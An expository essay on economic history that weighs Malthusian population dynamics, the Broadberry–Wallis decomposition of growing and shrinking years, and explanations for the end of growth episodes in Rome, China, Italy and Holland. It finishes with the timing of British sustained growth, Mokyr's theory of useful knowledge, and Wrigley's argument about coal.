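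The second equation has weaker support. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated a at 0.49, close to the value in the example, but their estimate of f depends on how many days people worked. If the working year was constant, doubling income raised population growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and the margin of error includes zero. If people worked fewer days when daily wages were high, annual incomes rose less than daily wages between 1270 and 1440, by 70% rather than 161%. The same population changes then correspond to a smaller rise in income, so the response appears about three times as strong, with f around 0.009.

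The half-life is 356 years in the first case and 115 in the second. The simple formula gives 157 years for the second case, but the half-life is shorter in their model because capital per worker also falls as land becomes scarcer.

Earlier studies of England differ just as widely. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson (2002) found a half-life of 107 years, while Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills (2009) found a half-life of 431 years. Bouscasse and colleagues also cite research by Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck on Valencia, where population adjusted very slowly after Spain expelled the Moriscos, its converts from Islam, in 1609.

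*Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau 2023) used published estimates of how births, marriages and deaths responded to income. At the middle of the range for England, a 10% rise in income made the next generation a little over 3% larger. A later version of the paper (Deseau 2023) estimates that half of an income gain in England disappeared within 112 years. Regressions on many countries most often gave a figure of about 120 years. However, these regressions measure how quickly income returned to normal for any reason, including recovery from a war, so they do not isolate the effect of population.

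Jakob Madsen and colleagues (2019) studied 17 countries between 900 and 1870 and concluded instead that population growth absorbed gains within a few decades. Deseau objects that much of their data is interpolated, meaning that they estimated the values between known dates. That is a serious problem for a study of timing, and the estimates of slower absorption are more credible, at least for England, where the records are best.

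A half-life of a century or more is hard to reconcile with Goldstone's view that population growth ends an efflorescence within two or three generations. With a half-life of 115 years, an economy loses only about 36% of a gain in 75 years. Population would have to respond much more strongly than it did in England to end an episode that quickly by itself.

Even a slow population response to income can have large effects if it lasts long enough. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that rising annual incomes explain most of the increase, even with their small estimate of f. They fitted the model to the same period, so the result is not an independent test of it. Later in the nineteenth century, birth rates began to fall as incomes rose, which the model does not allow for.

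### The high-level equilibrium trap

The basic model takes technology as given, but the historian Mark Elvin tried to explain why it stopped improving in China. His starting point in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) was a machine for spinning hemp thread that the official Wang Zhen described in 1313. It had 32 spindles and could run on water power. Elvin thought it was not far behind the machines that Europeans developed in the eighteenth century, but the Chinese later stopped using it.

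Elvin argued that China's success in farming eventually discouraged further innovation. Over the centuries, farmers adopted better seeds, more fertiliser and more irrigation, until they had made nearly all the improvements possible without modern science. Population grew with each improvement, and the surplus above subsistence shrank. Labour became cheap, while land, wood and metal became expensive, so it made more sense to save materials and use more workers than to build expensive labour-saving machines. Poor families also had little to spend on manufactured goods. China's excellent water transport further weakened the incentive to innovate, because merchants could relieve local shortages by bringing in goods from elsewhere instead of looking for new ways to make them.

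Elvin called this a high-level equilibrium trap. Sophisticated methods and busy markets let the land support an enormous population, but a small improvement would only add more people. In the model's terms, income had fallen to y* and A had reached a ceiling that only new techniques from outside could raise.

Cheap labour makes labour-saving machines less profitable, but it makes inventions that save land, fuel or metal more profitable, so it is not by itself a reason for invention to stop. Elvin's argument therefore also depends on the claim that traditional farming had reached its limit. But Broadberry and colleagues estimate that China's total output nearly quadrupled between 1400 and 1780, mostly because farmers grew more grain. If farming still had so much room to expand, its limits cannot explain why textile machinery stopped improving centuries earlier.

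The economist Justin Yifu Lin also objected in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995) that China did not become steadily more crowded, because invasions and epidemics repeatedly reduced its population. In Broadberry's figures, population was 43% lower in 1400 than in 1120. Labour should then have been scarce enough to make machines worthwhile again, but no wave of labour-saving inventions followed.

Carl Riskin questioned whether the surplus had ever disappeared. In *Surplus and Stagnation in Modern China* (1975), he estimated that more than a quarter of China's output in 1933 was above what the population needed to subsist. If so, China had resources it could have invested, and the obstacle was how their owners chose to use them. By 1933 China had some modern industry, so the surplus in 1800 may have been smaller.

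Elvin's account best fits the late eighteenth century, when total output was still rising but income per head was falling. It explains much less well why invention slowed after the Song.

### Which declines can population explain?

The first equation gives a simple check on the episodes described earlier. If technology and land stay the same and a is 0.5, it predicts the change in income per head from the change in population alone. The table compares these predictions with the historical estimates, which for Greece are of consumption per head.

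| Period | Change in population | Predicted change in income per head | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song China, 1020–1120 | +153% | −37% | −28% |
| Qing China, 1700–1780 | +122% | −33% | −34% |
| China, 1120–1400 | −43% | +32% | +5% |
| Spain, 1341–1374 | −5% | +3% | −34% |
| Spain, 1572–1647 | +5% | −2% | −40% |
| Core Greece, about 300 BC to after AD 400 | −67% | +73% | −50% |

Population growth was large enough to account for the falling incomes in Song and Qing China. The close match for the Qing is partly luck, because income per head is output divided by population, so an error in the disputed 1700 population figure would change both columns.

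The second equation fits China less well. Under the Song, population grew by 0.9% a year between 1020 and 1120. With f at 0.01, income would have had to be about 2.5 times y* to cause this growth, and there is no evidence in the estimates that it was. Either the Chinese responded to income much more strongly than the English, or population grew for other reasons, such as peace after a long period of war. Better counting may also have exaggerated the growth.

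Holland poses a different problem for the model, because its income per head stayed high throughout the eighteenth century but its population did not grow. In the model, a constant population means income is at y*, so y* must have risen a great deal. Later marriage and deaths in unhealthy towns could have raised it. But if y* can change that much, the model alone cannot predict how much of a gain an economy will keep.

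The model fails for Spain and Greece. In Spain after 1572, population growth accounts for about two percentage points of a 40% fall in income. In Greece, the population fell by two-thirds. This should have left the survivors with more land and a higher income each, as the Black Death did in England, but their consumption per person fell by half.

Some Malthusian models predict a sudden decline rather than a slow one. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled farmers who settle new land. Birth and death rates stay constant while there is surplus food, which can be a long time. Then, over a brief transition, food runs short, deaths rise and births fall, and the population remains poor indefinitely. Such a model could explain why prosperity ended suddenly. But the shortage comes from having too many people for the land, so the model cannot explain why a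 much smaller Greek population was poorer.

For population and income to fall together, an economy must lose technology or land. Income drops at once, and then population shrinks, which slowly brings income back to y*. If the amount of land in use did not change, A in Greece must have fallen by about 70%. A includes knowledge of farming, but most of the loss must have been in its other parts: trade, tools, buildings and public order.

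## What turned growth into decline?

Population growth cannot explain the declines in Greece and Spain. Economic historians have blamed such declines on war, disease, climate, and powerful groups that blocked new methods. Some also argue that growth based on trade stops by itself once merchants have connected the available markets. How these causes matter depends on whether the economies that escaped decline grew faster in good years or lost less in bad ones.

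### Growing years and shrinking years

Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, split the long-run growth of income per head into two parts:

g = f₊ × g₊ + f₋ × g₋

Here g is average annual growth in income per head over about fifty years or more. In the formula, f₊ is the share of years in which income per head rose, and g₊ is average growth in those years. Similarly, f₋ is the share of years in which it fell, and g₋, which is negative, is the average change in those years.

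In Britain between 1700 and 1750, income per head rose by an average of 4.76% in half of the years and fell by an average of 4.31% in the other half. Growing years therefore added 2.38 percentage points a year (0.50 × 4.76) and shrinking years subtracted 2.15 points (0.50 × 4.31), leaving growth of 0.23% a year. The table compares this with Britain after 1800, and with 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia. Rounding can make the contributions differ slightly from the product of the other columns.

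| | Share of years shrinking | Rate when growing | Rate when shrinking | Contribution of growing | Contribution of shrinking | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700–1750 | 50% | 4.76% | −4.31% | 2.38 | −2.15 | 0.23% |
| Britain, 1800–1870 | 39% | 3.00% | −2.73% | 1.85 | −1.05 | 0.79% |
| 18 countries, 1820–1870 | 34% | 3.88% | −3.04% | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40% |
| 18 countries, 1950–2008 | 12% | 3.06% | −1.23% | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55% |

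Britain's average growth rate more than tripled even though its economy grew more slowly in its good years. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, Broadberry and Wallis (2025) attribute 79% of the improvement across the 18 countries to less shrinking and 21% to more growing. They conclude that economists have put too much effort into explaining why economies grow and too little into why they stop shrinking.

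### Does less shrinking explain faster growth?

The arithmetic makes less shrinking look more important whenever an economy becomes steadier, whatever made it grow faster. Suppose an economy alternates between growing by 6% and shrinking by 6% a year, and later between growing by 3.5% and shrinking by 2.5%. Ignoring compounding, average growth rises from zero to 0.5% a year. Growing years add 1.25 percentage points less to the average than before, and shrinking years subtract 1.75 points less, so by this method less shrinking explains 350% of the improvement. Yet most of the change came from good and bad years becoming milder by the same amount, which by itself added nothing to average growth.

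The same holds for any economy. If V is the average size of the yearly change, ignoring whether it is up or down, then:

contribution of growing = (V + g) / 2

contribution of shrinking = −(V − g) / 2

If V, the average size of annual changes in either direction, stays constant, a rise in average growth comes equally from more growing and less shrinking, whatever its cause. Less shrinking accounts for more than half of the rise only if V falls. In the 18 countries, V fell from 3.55 to 2.88, and less shrinking accounted for 79% of the rise instead of 50%. This also weakens one of Broadberry and Wallis's arguments against technology as the cause. They argue that faster technical progress would have raised growth in good years, when in fact it fell. But faster progress could produce the same pattern if the economy also became steadier.

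Errors in old records also increase V. In *British Business Cycles, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2022) warn that the British accounts exaggerate yearly swings between about 1550 and 1720. Crop yields for that period come from inventories of dead farmers' goods, often for fewer than ten farms a year. They therefore rescaled the swings using the volatility of farm prices, which are available more consistently.

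The 2025 version of Broadberry and Wallis's paper has much smaller swings for 1700–1750, probably because of this correction. In the 2017 figures, the contribution of shrinking improved by 1.24 points between 1700–1750 and 1750–1800, while that of growing fell by 1.04. In the 2025 figures, the changes are 0.42 and 0.14. Most of the original contrast between the two periods seems to have come from sparse records.

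Some of the decline in volatility was real, though. Broadberry and colleagues find that British recessions became milder after about 1670, and the records since 1720 are good. The shift away from farming, with its unreliable harvests, helped steady the economy. Broadberry and Wallis combined the medieval performance of each sector with the smaller farm share of 1841. Average output growth between 1270 and 1348 hardly changed, and they concluded that the shift explains little. But the negative contribution of shrinking years to that average fell by about a quarter in size, from −2.73 to −1.98.

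Comparing countries also supports their claim. Between 1348 and 1870, Britain had 35 runs of at least three consecutive years of growth, the Netherlands and Spain had 34 each, and Italy had 40. Runs of decline were much less common in Britain (19) and the Netherlands (17) than in Spain (25) and Italy (29). The North Sea countries therefore pulled ahead without more growth spurts. However, *Two Concerns about the Interpretation of the Estimates of Historical National Accounts* cautions that the national series were estimated in very different ways. A smoother series has longer runs in both directions, which may be why Italy leads both counts.

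Separating the years when income grew from the years when it fell is more useful for explaining how an episode ended. In Holland, income per head fell in 38% of years between 1550 and 1600, and in 54% of years over the next half-century. Average growth dropped from 0.78% a year to 0.02% because bad years became more frequent. Growth in good years was as strong as before, and the declines in bad years were slightly smaller.

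### War and conquest

War destroys livestock, mills and canals, and governments tax what is left to pay for the fighting. The damage is often temporary. Broadberry and Wallis argue that wars made economies shrink more often and more deeply, but that fast recoveries offset most of this, even after the two world wars. Losses last only when war takes away something that does not return with peace, such as territory, access to markets or a government able to maintain dykes and protect trade. Broadberry and Wallis call the result Smithian shrinking, the reverse of Smithian growth through trade.

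Northern China suffered damage of this kind twice. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, captured the Song capital Kaifeng in 1127 and ruled the north as the Jin dynasty. In 1128 a Song commander broke the Yellow River dykes to slow the Jurchen advance, and the river shifted course across some of China's most populous farmland. The Mongols attacked the Jin in 1211 and finished conquering them in 1234. Jin officials had registered more than seven million households in the early thirteenth century, while Mongol registers of the mid-1230s listed little more than one million. The gap greatly exaggerates the deaths, because many of the missing families had fled south or belonged to Mongol nobles who kept them out of the count, but the north clearly lost a large part of its population.

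The conquests do not explain the changes in Chinese living standards. Income per head had been falling for a century before Kaifeng fell, and by 1400 it was slightly higher than in 1120. The Song dynasty also survived in the south until 1279, with a busy sea trade and a large capital at Hangzhou. The evidence that war shrank the Chinese economy is much clearer than the evidence that it lowered income per head.

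The Dutch case fits even less well with a simple theory that war turns growth into decline. Holland's economy boomed during the revolt against Spain, which lasted from 1568 to 1648. Little of the fighting reached Holland's main towns after the 1570s, and the war helped Holland by ruining Antwerp, a competitor. When Spain recaptured Antwerp in 1585, many of the city's merchants and craftsmen moved north.

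Later wars were more costly. The Dutch fought England three times between 1652 and 1674, France invaded in 1672, and the second of two long wars against Louis XIV ended in 1713. By then interest on the public debt took most of the province of Holland's ordinary tax revenue, and in 1715 the Republic's central treasury stopped paying interest for nine months. The government raised much of the interest from taxes on food, drink and fuel, which pushed up wages and made Dutch goods more expensive abroad, though most of the interest stayed in the country because the Dutch owed most of the debt to each other. The English Navigation Act of 1651 had also stopped Dutch ships from bringing other countries' goods to England, and France had raised its tariffs in 1667.

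Productivity estimates suggest that the decline began before most of this. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour, capital and skills used to produce it. Broadberry and Wallis, using figures from van Zanden and van Leeuwen, estimate that it grew by 0.64% a year in Holland between 1540 and 1620, then fell by 1.04% a year until 1665, when it was only about 4% above its 1540 level. Idle ships and lost customers are a more likely reason for the fall than a loss of know-how among shipbuilders and weavers. Ending the period in 1665 may exaggerate the fall, because the second war with England began that year. Income per head had already levelled off in the 1590s, long before the expensive wars. The wars therefore better explain why Dutch growth did not resume than why it stopped.

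Some scholars think war did Europe more good than harm. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that frequent wars raised death rates and so left more land for the survivors, while Philip Hoffman emphasises military inventions that later had civilian uses. Broadberry and Wallis object that these scholars overlook the economic contractions that wars caused.

### Disease and climate

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper argues that nature helped build and destroy the Roman economy. The empire expanded in a warm, wet and stable climate that lasted until about AD 150. Soldiers returning from Mesopotamia brought the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, in 165, and another epidemic followed in the mid-third century. Large volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 cooled the northern hemisphere. In 541, under the emperor Justinian, bubonic plague broke out, and Harper believes it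 killed as much as half the population it reached.

The strongest evidence for plague as a cause is that lead pollution in Greenland's ice fell sharply during the second- and third-century plagues, and that geneticists have recovered the plague bacterium from sixth-century graves. Nobody knows the death tolls. Estimates for the second-century Antonine plague range from about 2% of the empire's people to about a third. In *The Justinianic Plague: An Inconsequential Pandemic?* (2019), Lee Mordechai and colleagues looked for effects of the sixth-century plague in papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen, and found no clear sign of mass death. Defenders of the higher estimates reply that such records are too patchy to rule it out.

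In a 2018 reply to Harper, John Haldon and colleagues also accuse him of treating a varied empire as if it had one climate and one fate. Much of the eastern Mediterranean prospered in the fourth and fifth centuries, after both earlier epidemics, while the western provinces collapsed. The Antonine plague struck both halves, so it cannot by itself explain why they diverged.

Epidemics also don't easily explain poverty, because the survivors often earned more, as they did in England after the Black Death and probably in the Abbasid lands. Scheidel found signs of this in Egypt after the Antonine plague, where wages seem to have risen relative to prices and land rents seem to have fallen, though he had few figures. A plague lowers income per head only if the damage to trade and government outweighs the benefit of less crowding, as seems to have happened in Spain after 1348.

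Bruce Campbell, who helped compile the British accounts, treats disease and climate less as independent causes. In *The Great Transition* (2016), he argues that several problems reinforced each other after about 1270. The climate became less stable, sheep and cattle diseases spread, wars and the loss of the crusader port of Acre in 1291 disrupted trade, and population growth had left many families without reserves. The plague then hit a society already in difficulty. Broadberry and colleagues' finding that England's total output mostly shrank between the 1310s and the 1370s fits this chronology.

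Campbell's theory explains well why a run of bad weather was so deadly in the 1310s. It is less clear that Europe was heading for a long decline before the plague. England's population had recovered from the famine by 1348, and Spanish income per head was still rising in the 1330s. Cold weather did not prevent later growth in England, where income per head rose by more than half between 1650 and 1700, during one of the coldest stretches of the past thousand years.

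### Rulers, elites and guilds

New methods can also stop appearing because somebody blocks them. The historian of technology Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period," as quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free*. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. To explain it, Mokyr (1994), *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, argues that people whose livelihoods are threatened by innovation will use politics to suppress it. Success can make the problem worse, because people who grew rich from the last new method have a reason to oppose the next one.

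Competition between states limits this power. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012) reprints a passage in which Mokyr contrasts closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state with western Europe. A European ruler who rejected an invention risked seeing a rival adopt it, and inventors who met hostility could move abroad. Europe as a whole could therefore keep advancing even if no single country stayed inventive for long (Cardwell's law), as the lead passed from Italy to Holland and then to England.

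The ribbon loom let one worker weave many ribbons at once, and hand weavers fought it across Europe. Several towns restricted it, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout his territories. Basel allowed the looms and became a centre of ribbon making. The ban harmed the places that enforced it without stopping the technology.

Mokyr's theory applies less well to whole economies. Italy consisted of competing states, yet it still lost its lead. Song China was highly inventive despite being a large empire, but it also faced powerful rivals on its northern border, so historians can cite it for or against him. The law is also hard to test, since "historically short" could mean fifty years or three hundred. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr claims only that politics helps decide which societies lead in technology and for how long, and he adds that nothing in economic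 history has necessary or sufficient conditions.

Many specialists on Asia also reject the idea that its rulers were unusually hostile to business. Reviews in History's *Ten Years of Debate on the Origins of the Great Divergence* (2010) calls this view increasingly obsolete, because states everywhere obstructed trade. It also describes the argument that Asian empires grew less able to keep order and defend their territory, which would mean that merchants suffered more from weak government than from oppressive government. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) traces the gap between the Yangzi delta and north-western Europe to different paths of innovation, but slower innovation does not necessarily mean that anyone was blocking it.

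European guilds, the associations that controlled many urban crafts, are the most disputed case. Carlo Cipolla blamed guild rules and high taxes for the decline of Italian woollens. He argued that they kept manufacturers making expensive, old-fashioned cloth while the English and Dutch sold lighter, cheaper kinds. Venice produced almost 29,000 woollen cloths in 1602 and only about 2,000 a year a century later.

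S. R. Epstein defended the guilds in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), arguing that they made it worthwhile to teach difficult skills by enforcing apprenticeship agreements. Without enforcement, a master could lose money on a boy who left as soon as he became useful, or a boy could spend years as a servant and learn nothing. Trained journeymen then spread techniques by travelling from town to town. Sheilagh Ogilvie replied with evidence from the German state of Württemberg, where weavers' guilds kept out women and outsiders, fixed prices and resisted new products. She argued that many guild trades did not need such long apprenticeships.

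They may both be right about different guilds. But guilds alone cannot explain when an economy declined, because they were also common during the Italian and Dutch booms. Northern Italy also remained inventive in silk. Around 1720, an Englishman copied its water-powered silk-throwing machines, which twisted raw silk into thread, for a mill in Derby.

Wallis, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue more broadly that in most societies powerful groups keep the peace by granting one another privileges that they would lose if they fought. Some of these privileges, such as monopolies, shut out newcomers. The bargain therefore holds back growth while it lasts, and its collapse can bring violence and a sudden fall in output. In modern data, the poorest countries grow about as fast as the richest in good years, but they shrink in 38% of years, compared with 16% for the richest. The theory fits this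 pattern, but political breakdown is only one possible reason for it, and slumps can also bring down governments.

### Exhausted gains from trade

Growth can end even if nothing goes wrong. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, notes that an economy can grow for decades or even centuries without new technology, through peace, money, credit, secure property and better communications. But further trade adds little once merchants have connected the regions, as in Temin's account of Rome.

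Suppose that connecting a country's markets can raise income by at most 20%, and that every fifty years the country achieves half of the remaining gain. Income is 10% higher after fifty years, 15% higher after a hundred and 17.5% higher after a hundred and fifty. Growth falls from 0.19% a year in the first period to 0.09% in the second and 0.04% in the third. People at the time would see this as stagnation, even though income would be higher than ever before.

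Holland fits this pattern best. It imported cheap grain from the Baltic, so its farmers could produce butter and cheese while other workers built ships, wove cloth and traded. By the early seventeenth century, few farmers were left to move into better-paid work, and Holland's merchants already carried much of northern Europe's trade. Income per head then stayed high for two centuries. The theory is also plausible for Rome and Song China, but too few price records survive to show whether their markets had stopped becoming more connected when growth slowed.

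Exhaustion predicts a plateau, so it cannot explain why consumption in Greece fell by half. It does make an economy more vulnerable to other causes of decline, because people who specialise depend on trade. Bryan Ward-Perkins describes an extreme case in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Under Roman rule, even ordinary households in Britain used good pottery from large workshops. After the empire withdrew in the early fifth century, the workshops lost their customers and closed, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel for centuries. The population was smaller and had plenty of land, but it had lost the markets that made specialised work possible.

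### Four endings compared

| Economy | War | Disease and climate | Obstruction | Exhausted trade gains | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Civil wars and invasions from the third century; loss of the western provinces in the fifth | Major epidemics from 165, with disputed death tolls | Little evidence that it started the decline | Plausible before the 160s | Growth may have slowed gradually; shocks then caused the decline |
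| Song China | Main cause of the fall in total output | Possible in the fourteenth century, hard to separate from war | Weak case | Plausible, but untested | Income per head fell gradually; total output fell after conquest |
| Northern Italy | Foreign invasions from 1494 to 1559, with no lasting fall in income per head | Plague raised incomes after 1348; another killed about a third of the population in 1629–1630 | Plausible for woollens, weak for silk | Plausible, as rivals took over its markets | Gradual loss of its lead, then a sharp fall after the 1720s |
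| Holland | Debt, taxes and foreign trade barriers after 1650 | Minor | Foreign barriers probably mattered more than guilds | Best fit | Gradual stagnation at a high level |

The clearest cause in the table is conquest in northern China, but it explains only the fall in total output. Population growth better explains the earlier fall in Chinese income per head and northern Italy's loss of its gains from the Black Death. Italy's later decline is harder to attribute to any shock. The plague of 1629–1630 came in the middle of a period when income per head was roughly stable, and the worst fall began almost a century later, when population was rising again.

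For Rome, the answer depends on when growth ended. The Antonine plague is a plausible cause only if growth continued into the second century, as Temin thinks. Scheidel has growth ending more than a century before the plague. Neither view explains the collapse of the west in the fifth century, which had more direct causes in civil war, invasion and the loss of tax revenue.

Historians cannot measure how much each cause contributed to the Dutch decline, because they cannot observe what would have happened without, for example, the wars against Louis XIV. But none of these causes was bound to end growth. Britain's economy kept growing despite guilds, harsh winters, frequent wars and a public debt that in 1815 was about twice its annual national income.

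## What was different about the industrial acceleration?

Any explanation of why Britain's growth continued depends on when that growth began, because a cause that appeared in 1780 cannot explain growth that started in 1600.

### When did sustained growth begin?

Bouscasse and colleagues tried to separate productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1870 from the swings in wages that plagues and recoveries caused. Their simplest version rests on one equation:

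change in productivity = change in real wages + a × change in population

All changes are in logarithms, and a again measures how far extra people push wages down. They estimated a at 0.70 by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, before and after the Black Death, which killed workers without changing technology. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. With this estimate, if population rises by 10% and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7%, since the extra workers would otherwise have pushed wages down by that much.

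The fuller versions include capital, which lowers the estimate of a, and allow for land becoming less important after 1760. Every version estimates productivity growth at roughly zero before 1600, but the estimates for later periods vary widely.

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Productivity growth per decade, from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
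| Capital added | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
| The same, with changes in days worked | 3% | 6% |

The published article uses the third row as its main result. The main estimates of productivity growth changed between drafts. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810. In their 2023 draft, they estimated 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% after that. Productivity here is whatever the model cannot otherwise explain, even profits from colonies, so estimated productivity growth falls as the model explains more in other ways.

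Even in the main version, the margins of error for the two periods slightly overlap, at 1% to 4% a decade before 1800 and 3% to 8% afterwards. The starting date is also uncertain. All versions give 1600 as the most likely date, but in the simplest version the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%. Growth therefore probably began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and limited the powers of the crown. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this settlement laid the foundation for growth by making property secure. If growth began earlier, its causes may lie in the sixteenth century, when Henry VIII sold off monastery land, printing made books cheap, and London began to grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, though the dates alone are not enough to determine which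 of these mattered.

Goldstone (2021) argues that nothing like modern growth existed before 1750, and perhaps before 1800. Using Broadberry's own figures, he finds that nearly all the growth in English income per head between the 1270s and the 1750s happened in two half-centuries of falling population, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700. Without those two spurts, income per head in 1750 would have been only 12% higher than in 1270, instead of 135%.

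He attributes the second spurt to the "new draperies", light cloths that sold well abroad and drew many workers into spinning and weaving. Industrial output per head rose by 73% between 1650 and 1700, but by less than 9% in the next fifty years. Goldstone calculates that if population had grown by 0.6% a year in the late seventeenth century, as it had before, income per head would hardly have risen. This overstates the effect of population growth, because he keeps output the same even though there would have been many more workers. If a is 0.5, the faster population growth would have cut income growth from 0.79% a year to about 0.46%, which is still fast for the period.

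Growth in the eighteenth century is harder to establish because historians disagree about farm output. Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that output per head rose between 1750 and 1800. Robert Allen, and separately Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci, find that it fell by about 25%, and Clark finds a fall of 35%. Goldstone is particularly doubtful about the livestock figures, which imply that the British each ate nearly 84 pounds of meat a year in the 1800s, slightly more than the beef and pork the average person in China ate in 2018. Records of soldiers and prisoners also show that people born towards 1800 were shorter than those born around 1770. When Goldstone assumes that farm output per head fell by 25%, growth in income per head from the 1750s to the 1800s drops from 0.39% a year to 0.20%, close to the average since the thirteenth century.

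In his reply to Goldstone, Broadberry accepts the arithmetic for the sake of argument but not the conclusion. Population was growing by 0.77% a year, the fastest in centuries, and income per head was still rising, when under the old pattern it should have been falling. Economists usually define modern growth as this combination of rising population and rising income per head.

Goldstone also compares income levels, and finds a ceiling of about $1,800 a year in 1990 dollars that many societies approached but none clearly exceeded before 1800. On his figures, Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 were within 15% of Italy's peak around 1450, and the richest parts of China had passed Britain's 1750 level as early as 1020. The Chinese figure is weak because it assumes that the richest regions were 75% above a national average that is itself disputed. Broadberry points out a problem with the British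 figure too. Historians fix British income in 1840 and work backwards, so slower growth in the late eighteenth century would mean that Britain was richer in 1750, by about 10% on Goldstone's own correction. That would strengthen the case that Britain had already passed the earlier peaks by then.

On the traditional view, Europe began pulling ahead of Asia much earlier, in about 1500. In his comment on the Chinese estimates, Solar wrote that a sixteenth-century date is still possible if the high estimate of China's income around 1700 is wrong. Broadberry and colleagues prefer the eighteenth century. Part of the gap opened because income in China was falling, so its date is weak evidence of when growth in Britain became self-sustaining.

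Distinguishing productivity from income resolves much of the dispute. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate in their main version that, at constant productivity, a 1% rise in population lowers wages by 0.54% (a = 0.54). Productivity growth of 2% a decade could then support population growth of about 3.7% a decade without any fall in wages. Britain's population grew by about 3% a decade in the first half of the eighteenth century and by 8% in the second. Productivity growth of 2% would therefore have slightly more than offset population growth in the first half but not in the second, which fits the slow rise and later stagnation in wages. So productivity could have been growing since 1600 even though most people gained little until after 1800.

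Better evidence on farm output between 1750 and 1800 would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. Even so, 1600 would not have been an obvious turning point to people alive at the time. Dutch productivity had grown about three times as fast as English productivity during Holland's boom, and then fell. Historians call the English growth sustained only because it never reversed.

### Knowing why a technique works

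Mokyr argues that the acceleration did not reverse because inventors began to understand why their techniques worked. The official essay on the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, half of which went to Mokyr, describes two kinds of useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge covers regularities in nature and explains why something works. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as recipes and drawings. Before the Industrial Revolution, most innovation relied on prescriptive knowledge alone.

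A craftsman who has a recipe but no explanation of why it works can improve it only by trial and error. He doesn't know which ingredient matters, whether the method would work with another material, or which experiments are a waste of time. He soon runs out of promising changes, and progress stops. With an explanation, he can find new applications and rule out hopeless projects, such as perpetual motion machines. The devices that result raise new questions for scientists, whose answers lead to more devices.

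The French confectioner Nicolas Appert had worked out by 1810 that food kept for years if he sealed it in jars and boiled them, but he didn't know why. Canners kept having failures they couldn't explain until Louis Pasteur showed in the 1860s that microbes cause decay. With the steam engine, the science came before the invention. Natural philosophers discovered in the 1640s that air has weight, and Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used that weight to push a piston into a partial vacuum. Goldstone (2015) thinks it was crucial that British mechanics, not only scholars, knew about atmospheric pressure.

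The spinning machines that started the cotton industry, however, required only science that a medieval clockmaker already had. An essay on Mokyr from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, acknowledges that most early industrial inventions came before their scientific explanation. Engineers also made progress through methodical testing, without much theory. In the 1750s John Smeaton built model water wheels, changed one dimension at a time, and found that a wheel was about twice as efficient when water fell onto it from above as when water pushed it from below.

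Mokyr's theory is therefore more convincing about why growth continued after about 1820 than about why it began. The first wave of inventions could have ended like the Dutch boom, but chemistry and later electricity provided new industries when the first ones matured. According to the Nobel Prize's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) page, he also thinks growth requires a society that is open to new ideas and willing to accept change. These conditions are hard to measure, so researchers risk inferring them from the growth they are supposed to explain. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) praises the prizewinners but says the committee overstated their achievement, because economists have not yet fully explained growth through innovation.

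### Coal and the limit set by land

The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that land limited every earlier economy because almost all its energy came from plants. People and draught animals needed food, and fires needed wood. Getting more heat or muscle power meant taking land away from some other use. Coal formed from ancient forests, so miners could supply energy without using up farmland. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley estimates the energy used in England and Wales from each source, in petajoules. One petajoule is the heat from roughly 35,000 tonnes of coal.

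Firewood consumption hardly changed between 1560 and 1750, at about 22 petajoules a year, while total energy use more than tripled. If a hectare of managed woodland grows five tonnes of dry wood a year, and each tonne gives 16 gigajoules of heat, the hectare yields 80 gigajoules a year. Replacing one petajoule of coal a year would therefore take 12,500 hectares of woodland. England and Wales cover about 15.1 million hectares.

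| Year | Energy from coal (petajoules) | Coal's share of all energy | Woodland needed to replace it (million hectares) | Share of the area of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 6.9 | 11% | 0.1 | under 1% |
| 1700 | 84.0 | 50% | 1.1 | 7% |
| 1750 | 140.8 | 61% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 1800 | 408.7 | 79% | 5.1 | 34% |
| 1850 | 1,689.1 | 92% | 21.1 | 140% |

By 1850, replacing coal with wood would have required more than the two countries' entire land area. If woodland grew half as fast as assumed here, they would have run out of land soon after 1800.

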